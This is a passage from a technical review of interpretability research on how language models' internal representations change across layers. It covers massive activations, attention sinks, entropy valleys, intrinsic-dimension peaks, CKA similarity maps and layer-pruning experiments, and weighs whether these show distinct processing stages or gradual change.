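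In LLaMA-2-7B, they occur in two of the 4,096 coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. In LLaMA-2-13B, they occur only on the first token. Mistral-7B also has them on punctuation and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "of" and "and".

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace massive activations to a single coordinate in the input to one MLP. When this coordinate passes a certain value, the MLP's output becomes a mixture of a few fixed columns of its weights, which already have the shape of a massive activation. The coordinate's position is fixed for each model, and whether its value must be high or low to produce this effect depends on the model.

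Massive activations are necessary for the trained models to work. When Sun and colleagues set these activations to zero at the layer where they first appeared in LLaMA-2-13B, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 71.9% to 37.5%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 71.9%, so the values must be large but need not vary with the text. Sun and colleagues therefore compare them to bias terms, the constants that many networks add to their weighted sums.

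The dominant datapoints of image classifiers, by contrast, depend on the content of the image. Sun and colleagues also found that language models did not develop massive activations when they were trained with explicit constants that their attention mechanisms could use instead. Like the blocks in image classifiers, massive activations are common but can be prevented by changing the training.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations in Gemma-3 exceeded 65,536, which is too large for a common 16-bit number format. This led to infinite values when the model was run or fine-tuned.

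### Attention sinks and low-entropy middle layers

Tokens with massive activations usually receive a lot of attention. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head gives the available tokens weights that add up to 1. Many heads give most of their weight to the first token, even though it carries little information about the text. A token that receives such a large weight despite carrying little information is called an attention sink. The head copies almost nothing from the sink, so it can leave the other tokens nearly unchanged by giving the sink a large weight.

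The middle layers of many language models also have low spectral entropy. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measure it in two ways. Prompt entropy uses all the tokens of one text as the point cloud, while dataset entropy uses one average vector per text. They found that entropy dipped markedly in the middle layers of models that predict the next token, but changed less in BERT, an encoder. Image transformers that predict one piece of a picture at a time had a similar dip, so Skean and colleagues consider the training objective more important than the type of data.

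Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, attribute both the sinks and the low entropy to massive activations. Their point clouds contain all the tokens of one text, and they do not subtract the mean. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Without centering, the entropy depends on each direction's share of the total squared length, M + R. The first token contributes all of M along its own direction, so the largest share p₁ satisfies

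p₁ ≥ M/(M + R).

The full theorem gives a slightly higher bound by including how far the other vectors point along the same direction. As M grows relative to R, the largest share approaches 1 and the entropy approaches zero.

For example, suppose the first token has one coordinate of 2,000, and the 4,096 coordinates of each of 1,000 other tokens have a typical size of 0.3. M is then about 4 million and R about 369,000, so one direction accounts for at least 92% of the total. The entropy is at most 0.87, or 2.4 effective components. Without the first token, the same cloud could have up to 1,000 effective components. Subtracting the mean would hardly help, because one extreme point among 1,001 barely shifts the mean.

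Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the explanation on six models and 7,500 maths problems. When the first token's vector became very long, the entropy fell and attention moved to that token. Changes in the vector's length from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. Near the output, the other tokens' vectors grew longer and the entropy recovered. Gemma-7B reached the same imbalance by shortening the other tokens' vectors instead of lengthening the first token's.

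They also removed what the MLP in the first layer of Llama-3-8B adds to the first token. The massive activation then did not form, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B develop their massive activations in several steps, so preventing the valley required removing the contributions of several MLPs. In some models, the sinks remained even though the entropy no longer fell.

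This is strong evidence that massive activations cause the entropy valley in these models, but weaker evidence that the middle layers compress the text, because in the example above the entropy can collapse while the other 1,000 vectors stay exactly the same. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that classifiers work best on middle-layer vectors, which fits their view that compression helps, but this doesn't show that the ordinary tokens occupy fewer directions. Measuring the entropy without the first token would test that more directly.

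The explanation also may not cover every valley. Skean and colleagues found pronounced changes in the middle layers of Mamba, a language model that has no attention and therefore no attention sinks. Mamba could still have massive activations, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested only transformers.

### Why entropy can peak or fall in the same layers

Schulte and Rügamer found that spectral entropy rises steeply in the early layers of language models and falls later. Their result is compatible with the valley because their point clouds contain the last tokens of many texts and exclude the first token.

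| Study | Points in the cloud | First token | Mean subtracted | Spectral entropy across depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte and Rügamer | Last tokens of 10,000 texts | Left out | Yes | Rises early, falls later |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | All tokens of one text | Included | No | Low in the middle, recovers late |
| Goel and colleagues | 32 averages of selected tokens | Depends on the selection | No | Falls early, peaks at layers 27 to 28 |

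Goel and colleagues include the first token in their clouds only if the model is uncertain enough about the second. Because they don't center the data, whatever the averaged tokens have in common also counts as a large direction and lowers the entropy. Their late peak is therefore not directly comparable with the peak in last-token clouds.

Differences in text length alone could also create a dominant direction in clouds of text averages, such as those used for dataset entropy, even after centering. If the first token has a coordinate of 2,000 and the average includes it, that coordinate contributes 100 to the average of a 20-token text and 50 to that of a 40-token text, both far larger than an ordinary coordinate. Leaving the first token out of each average would avoid this.

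ID estimates are much less sensitive than entropy to a single extreme token. In a cloud of 1,024 tokens, the first token contributes only one of the 1,024 distance ratios. This explains how Viswanathan and colleagues could find a peak in the estimated ID of single texts in Llama-3-8B, even though Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found low entropy in the same model. The close match between ID and entropy in last-token clouds therefore does not extend to clouds that include a massive activation.

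### Massive activations on a similarity map

A massive activation could produce a block the same way dominant datapoints do. In the example with 1,000 other tokens, the first token accounts for about 92% of the variance in every layer where it has a massive activation. These layers would form a large block with sharp edges, even if they arranged the other tokens very differently. In LLaMA-2-7B, the block would run from about layer 2 to layer 30.

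Goel and colleagues report a map much like this one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with high similarity everywhere except at the two ends. A massive activation could be the cause if their selection kept the first token, but the small number of points would explain it equally well.

Other maps are less prone to this effect. Last-token clouds leave out the first token, and two of the sites that Lee and colleagues use come just after normalization, which gives all token vectors similar lengths. But Mistral-7B can have massive activations on punctuation and on words such as "of", so texts that end with such a token could still act as dominant datapoints in a last-token cloud. They would share a trivial feature, like the photographs with blue backgrounds.

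Removing the first token or the largest principal component and recomputing the CKA map would settle this for language models, but nobody appears to have published that test. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the massive activation from forming but measured entropy and attention, not CKA. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues removed leading components but examined the model's answers. For an all-token map, leaving the first token out of the CKA calculation requires no retraining and doesn't change the model's computation. If a block disappeared, it would have reflected that token alone. If it remained, removing the largest components one at a time would show whether its edges stay at the same layers.

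## Whether profiles across depth show stages of processing

An ID peak or a block is a feature of a plot. To conclude from it that the network starts doing something different at a certain layer, one needs five premises:

1. The boundary stays at about the same layer when the data or the estimator changes.
2. The architecture alone does not produce the boundary.
3. Independent measures place a boundary at the same layer.
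4. The network's function changes at that layer.
5. Interventions on the layers, such as deleting or reordering them, confirm the change.

The first three are not enough by themselves. For example, the massive activation that appears at layer 2 of Llama-2-7B results from training and would show up in vector lengths, spectral entropy and attention weights. But it acts much like a constant, so layer 2 need not mark a major change in how the model processes the text. A network can also have stages that don't appear in a profile. Llama-2-7B has no ID peak on exam questions, yet the way it groups them changes halfway through the network.

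### How stable the boundaries are

The ID peak mostly satisfies the first premise. Cheng and colleagues found that it starts at nearly the same layer for three sources of text, and that halving or doubling the neighbourhood scale barely changed the curves in any of their five models. Osman and colleagues still found the peak after varying how many different words their texts ended in. The exceptions come from more unusual point clouds, such as those for sentences with a clause embedded in the middle, or for tokens from the answers to 50 maths problems. However, TwoNN, GRIDE and the MLE all use ratios of neighbour distances, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

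The edges of the peak are less reliable than the peak itself. Cheng and colleagues place the start of the peak where the rising curve reaches the height at which the peak ends. Suppose the estimate rises by 5 per layer, from 10 at layer 4 to 40 at layer 10. If the peak ends at a height of 30, it starts at layer 8, but if it ends at a height of 20, it starts at layer 6. A change in the later layers can therefore move the start of the peak by two layers, even if the early layers stay the same.

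Blocks in image classifiers don't satisfy the first premise. Their size and position vary between training runs, and they can disappear when researchers compute the map without a small share of the test images.

In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, Usama and Jung (2026) computed CKA between all pairs of layers in 13 language models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each data point was the average vector of one of 512 web texts, cut to 128 tokens. They emphasize that, among pairs scoring at least 0.8, non-adjacent pairs outnumber adjacent ones by 3.6 to 15.9 times. This ratio is hard to interpret because any deep network has far more non-adjacent pairs, so it is easier to compare the share of each group that reaches 0.8. A network with 28 layers has 27 adjacent pairs and 351 others, so the ratio would be 13 if every pair passed the threshold.

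| Model | Layers | Adjacent pairs at 0.8 or above | Other pairs at 0.8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 25 of 25 | 300 of 300 (100%) |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 35 of 35 | 555 of 595 (93%) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 of 31 | 376 of 465 (81%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 30 of 31 | 182 of 465 (39%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 26 of 27 | 125 of 351 (36%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 of 35 | 114 of 595 (19%) |

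In Gemma-2-2B, every pair of layers has a CKA of at least 0.8, so at this threshold the whole network is one block. In Qwen3-4B, most pairs of distant layers score below 0.8. CKA's small-sample bias is unlikely to explain the high scores, since with 512 texts the bias alone would produce a score of 0.8 only if the participation ratio were above about 2,000. The models differ so much that a boundary found in one of them cannot be taken as typical of language models in general.

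### What the architecture contributes

The second premise holds for the intrinsic dimension (ID) peak in language models, which is absent before training. It is less clear whether it holds for image classifiers, where the order of convolutional and fully connected layers may account for part of the hump.

It also holds for blocks in the cases researchers have tested. The same ResNet can have a block or not, depending on its training data. ALBERT, which uses the same weights at every layer, developed two blocks only after fine-tuning. Residual addition alone produces a gradual fade.

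Unlike a sharp edge, high similarity can occur without any training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the hidden states of different language models on the same reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Small samples may have raised both figures. With 800 problems and 3,000 independently varying coordinates, unrelated data would have an expected CKA of 0.79.

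Even where the second premise holds, it rules out only one alternative to a stage of processing. The dominant datapoints of image classifiers also result from training, and they produce blocks that reflect background colours.

### Whether different measures find the same boundary

Information imbalance relative to the first layer peaks at about the same depth as the ID in most of the models that Cheng and colleagues studied. Kowshik and Loftus write that the two peaks "exactly coincided", but Cheng and colleagues claim only that the peaks largely overlap.

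Two further results support a boundary near the ID peak. For each layer, Cheng and colleagues counted how many of the following layers it predicts well (with an imbalance of at most 0.1). In Llama, OPT and Pythia, this count dips at the ID peak. Layers inside the peak contain similar information but predict later layers less well.

Cheng and colleagues also tracked how well the first layer predicts each layer and how well each layer predicts the last layer. Before the peak, neighbourhoods quickly become harder to predict from the first layer but hardly become better at predicting the last. This pattern changes at the peak in all five models. The later pattern varies between models, but in all of them the final layers become easier to predict from the first layer again.

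These results are not fully independent of the ID estimates, because both methods use the distances between neighbours in the same point clouds. If texts that end in the same word stop being neighbours at some layer, both measures could change there. Probes are a better check because they use labels instead of neighbour distances, and their accuracy levels off around the peak.

CKA would be another useful check, since it depends on the large principal components of the whole point cloud. Of the three alternatives to information imbalance that Cheng and colleagues tried, only linear CKA gave a similar pattern. But they used it to compare layers of different models, which does not show whether the ID peak and a block of similar layers within one model start and end at the same layers.

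The counts for LLaMA-3.1-8B allow a rough test of whether the ID peak matches a distinct block of similar layers. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, the peak covers roughly layers 7 to 20. If CKA were below 0.8 for all layers on different sides of an edge of the peak, high scores could occur only within three groups of 6, 14 and 12 layers, which contain 143 non-adjacent pairs. Usama and Jung counted 376 high-scoring non-adjacent pairs, so at least 233 of them cross an edge. The ID peak therefore does not correspond to a block with sharp edges at this threshold. A milder drop, say from 0.95 to 0.85, would not affect the counts. The two studies also measured different points, since Cheng and colleagues used the last tokens of short texts, while Usama and Jung averaged over longer ones.

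Lad and colleagues found blocks in CKA maps made from last-token vectors, including those of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. Because these vectors exclude the first token, a massive activation there cannot directly cause the blocks. Cheng and colleagues measured the ID of Pythia-2.8B, so this model has both an ID profile and a CKA map, although they come from different texts. Running GRIDE and CKA on the same set of its last-token vectors would show how the edges in the two profiles compare.

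### Whether the function changes at the boundary

Lad and colleagues support their four proposed stages with several kinds of evidence. Early attention heads give most of their weight to nearby tokens, and some join the pieces of a word. Linear probes that classify whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences work best in the middle layers. The logit lens's predictions are still very uncertain there, which suggests that the information is present before the model uses it to predict the next token.

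The logit-lens predictions become steadily more certain from about the midpoint of the network. Lad and colleagues also classified MLP neurons by their output weights. Prediction neurons, which raise the scores of particular tokens, begin to appear around the midpoint and are densest at about 85% of the depth. Suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens, come to outnumber prediction neurons near the end.

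The boundary at the midpoint does not match either edge of the ID peak. Both studies include Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, so its midpoint is layer 16. Its ID peak runs from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20, so the end of one proposed stage and the start of the next would both fall inside a single peak. The two accounts agree only loosely that models build up abstract features before turning them into predictions.

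Usama and Chang tested whether models with similar representations also reason similarly. They gave 14 models 800 problems on maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and compared the hidden states at the last token of each problem. They divided each model at the first layer where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs.

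This is consistent with a boundary between processing the input and producing the output, but does not establish one. The dividing layer is not necessarily where the decision occurs, because the probe may detect that a problem is difficult before the model has computed its answer. The averages also combine many layers on each side, so a gradual decline could produce the same difference. Late layers might differ between models partly because their final vectors have to produce scores for different vocabularies.

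The results on individual problems are stronger evidence against the idea that similar representations perform similar functions. CKA was higher between models that gave different answers (0.951) than between models that gave the same one (0.906). It was also higher on problems that few models solved (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). Maths problems were an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

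Usama and Chang also trained a probe on one model's hidden states to predict whether that model's answer would be correct, then applied the probe to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that predicted correctness changed only 1.5% of the answers, or 5.5% on problems that most models had solved. They conclude that models share this information but hardly use it to choose an answer.

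Small samples make some of these comparisons uncertain. The formula given for CKA is biased upward at the sample sizes used, 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones. The reported score for the five problems that every model solved is 0.912, but almost any two representations would have a high score with only five inputs. The result from removing the correctness directions is firmer because it does not depend on CKA.

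This study compared layers of different models. Within one model, high similarity is even weaker evidence of a shared function, because residual addition carries each vector forward. For example, Usama and Jung found that the first three layers of Qwen2.5-7B belong to the same group as the last few (their paper gives layers 25 to 27 in one passage and 19 to 27 in another). The first layers of a language model process the tokens and the last ones prepare a prediction, so layers with very different roles can have a high similarity score.

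### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Interventions test function more directly than measurements do. Lad and colleagues altered four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers, by either deleting one layer at a time while keeping the residual connection or swapping the order of two neighbouring layers. They ran the altered models on a million tokens of text from the Pile, without further training.

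The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. However, changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had similarly reported that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other barely affected the predictions.

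The first layer clearly has a special role. Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the embedding because it converts the starting vectors into the form the rest of the network uses. They also propose three boundaries deeper in the network, but deleting and swapping layers gives little evidence for them. If the boundaries were sharp, swapping two layers across one should do more damage than swapping two layers within a stage. Lad and colleagues instead describe severe damage at the ends of the network and robustness in between.

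They also interpret the blocks on their CKA maps as reflecting this robustness. However, small updates could explain both the blocks and the robustness. If a layer changes its input only slightly, its output is very similar to its input, and deleting it makes little difference to the next layer. The agreement between the map and the deletion results therefore does not confirm that the layers in a block form a stage.

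Another of their experiments is more informative about how function varies with depth. They ran each layer in a block of five consecutive layers twice before moving to the next (5, 5, 6, 6, and so on). Repeating layers in the second half of the network consistently made the predictions more certain, and repeating those at about 80% to 90% of the depth also improved results on standard tests. These results fit their proposal that the late layers sharpen an existing prediction, but they do not locate a boundary where the sharpening begins. Lad, Lee and colleagues called their account of the stages a framework in the preprint's abstract, but a hypothesis in the published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025).

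In the most relevant experiment on the ID peak, Baroni and colleagues removed layers at the peak, which especially affected predictions for nested sentences in four of six models. This supports a role for those layers in processing sentence structure. But removing a layer changes everything it computes, not just its ID, so the experiment does not show that the model needs a high ID to process sentence structure.

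### Pruning many layers at once

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed long runs of consecutive layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. For a given run length, they removed the run that least changed the direction of the last token's vector, then briefly trained the shortened model to repair the damage. Apart from the final layer, the deeper layers were usually the most similar to one another and the easiest to remove.

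Accuracy on MMLU stayed close to its original level and then fell sharply to chance once about 45% to 55% of the layers had been removed in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Over the same range, the repaired models' error in predicting the next token rose slowly and steadily. The sharp fall was therefore due to the multiple-choice test rather than a sudden loss of the ability to predict text.

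In Llama-2-70B, removing any layers reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter for reasoning but are less important for storing knowledge. Alternatively, small errors might build up when a model writes a long solution. To test this, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU questions before answering, and accuracy again stayed flat at first as layers were removed. This counts against the alternative explanation, although the intact model was much less accurate with written reasoning (about 43%) than without it (69%).

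Later results are less favourable to removing one long run of layers. Usama and Jung tried this on Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with their own method, which uses the full similarity map to sort the layers into groups. From each group it keeps only the layer with the largest angle between its input and output, and it doesn't average any weights. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. All the shortened models in the table have 14 of the original 28 layers and received the same brief retraining.

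| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All 28 layers | 6.67 |
| One layer per group, the one that changes its input most | 26.65 |
| One layer per group, the one most similar to the rest | 35.01 |
| The 14 layers that individually change their input most | 44.92 |
| One continuous run removed | 71.02 |

Grouping the layers worked better than choosing them individually in 12 of the 13 models, though in two of these the difference could be due to chance. It did worse in Mistral-7B, with a perplexity of 32.16, compared with 28.36 for individual choice. When Usama and Jung removed only about a third of the layers from three of the models, other methods did slightly better.

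However, the groups are not good candidates for processing stages. The target model size determines their number, so halving a 28-layer model always requires 14 groups, whatever the map looks like. For Qwen2.5-7B and most of the other models, the best results also came from groups based on cosine similarity. When Usama and Jung kept the most similar layer from each group in Qwen2.5-7B, the perplexity was 48.92 with groups based on CKA and 35.01 with groups based on cosine similarity.

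Layers in the same group are not interchangeable either. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, keeping the layer in each group that changed its input most gave a perplexity of 35.25, while keeping the layer most similar to the rest of its group gave 449.88. The choice should have mattered little if the layers in each group performed the same function. Usama and Jung suggest that one layer in a group contributes most and the others add little. Such a group is evidence of redundancy, but similarity scores alone do not identify which layer contributes most.

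### Which premises hold

| Premise | ID peak in language models | Blocks in image classifiers | Blocks in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable boundary | Mostly, but the exact edges depend on a convention | No | Varies with the model and point cloud |
| More than architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes in ALBERT, little tested elsewhere |
| Agreement between measures | Partly: probes agree, the match with CKA is unclear | Probe accuracy levels off in the block | Little tested |
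| Change in function | Likely near the peak, but not clearly at its edges | Weak evidence, since a few images can create the edge | Weak evidence, since layers with different roles can be similar |
| Confirmation by intervention | Limited, mainly from nested sentences | Deletions show redundancy | Deletions show redundancy, but similar layers are not interchangeable |

The ID peak is the better candidate for a processing stage. However, a stage needs a beginning and an end, and the evidence still identifies only a broad region of the network.

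### Stages or gradual change

The best case for stages draws on several kinds of evidence. Models first combine neighbouring tokens, then make information about meaning most accessible, and finally turn it into a prediction. Probes, attention patterns and neuron types all fit this order, and repeating layers has different effects at different depths. The ID also peaks, and neighbourhoods change most relative to the input, at about the depth where grammatical information becomes fully available. In OPT, the ID peak and the levelling-off of probe performance both come late.

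The best argument for gradual change starts from the residual stream, to which each layer adds an update. Attention to nearby tokens declines progressively with depth, and next-token predictions grow steadily more certain from the midpoint onward. Most single layers can be deleted or swapped with a neighbour with little loss of performance, and the prediction error of pruned models rises smoothly as more layers are removed. The sharp boundaries often come from a convention or a threshold, such as the inflection point used to mark the end of an ID peak or the 0.8 cutoff for a high CKA score.

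The evidence supports the order of operations better than it supports sharp boundaries between them. A network could shift gradually, over several layers, from combining tokens to predicting the next one. Lad and colleagues allow for this by saying that stages can overlap within a layer.

But a smooth profile does not prove that the underlying change is gradual. Lad and colleagues also point out that individual tokens may follow different paths through the network. Suppose every token switches abruptly from one kind of processing to another, with the switches spread across layers 8 to 20. The average over all tokens would change smoothly across those layers, although no single token changed gradually. ID and CKA cannot distinguish this from gradual change within each token, because both need many points and have no value for a single token. The logit lens can follow one token at a time, so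 it could show whether the smooth rise in certainty consists of many small steps or of sudden jumps at different layers.
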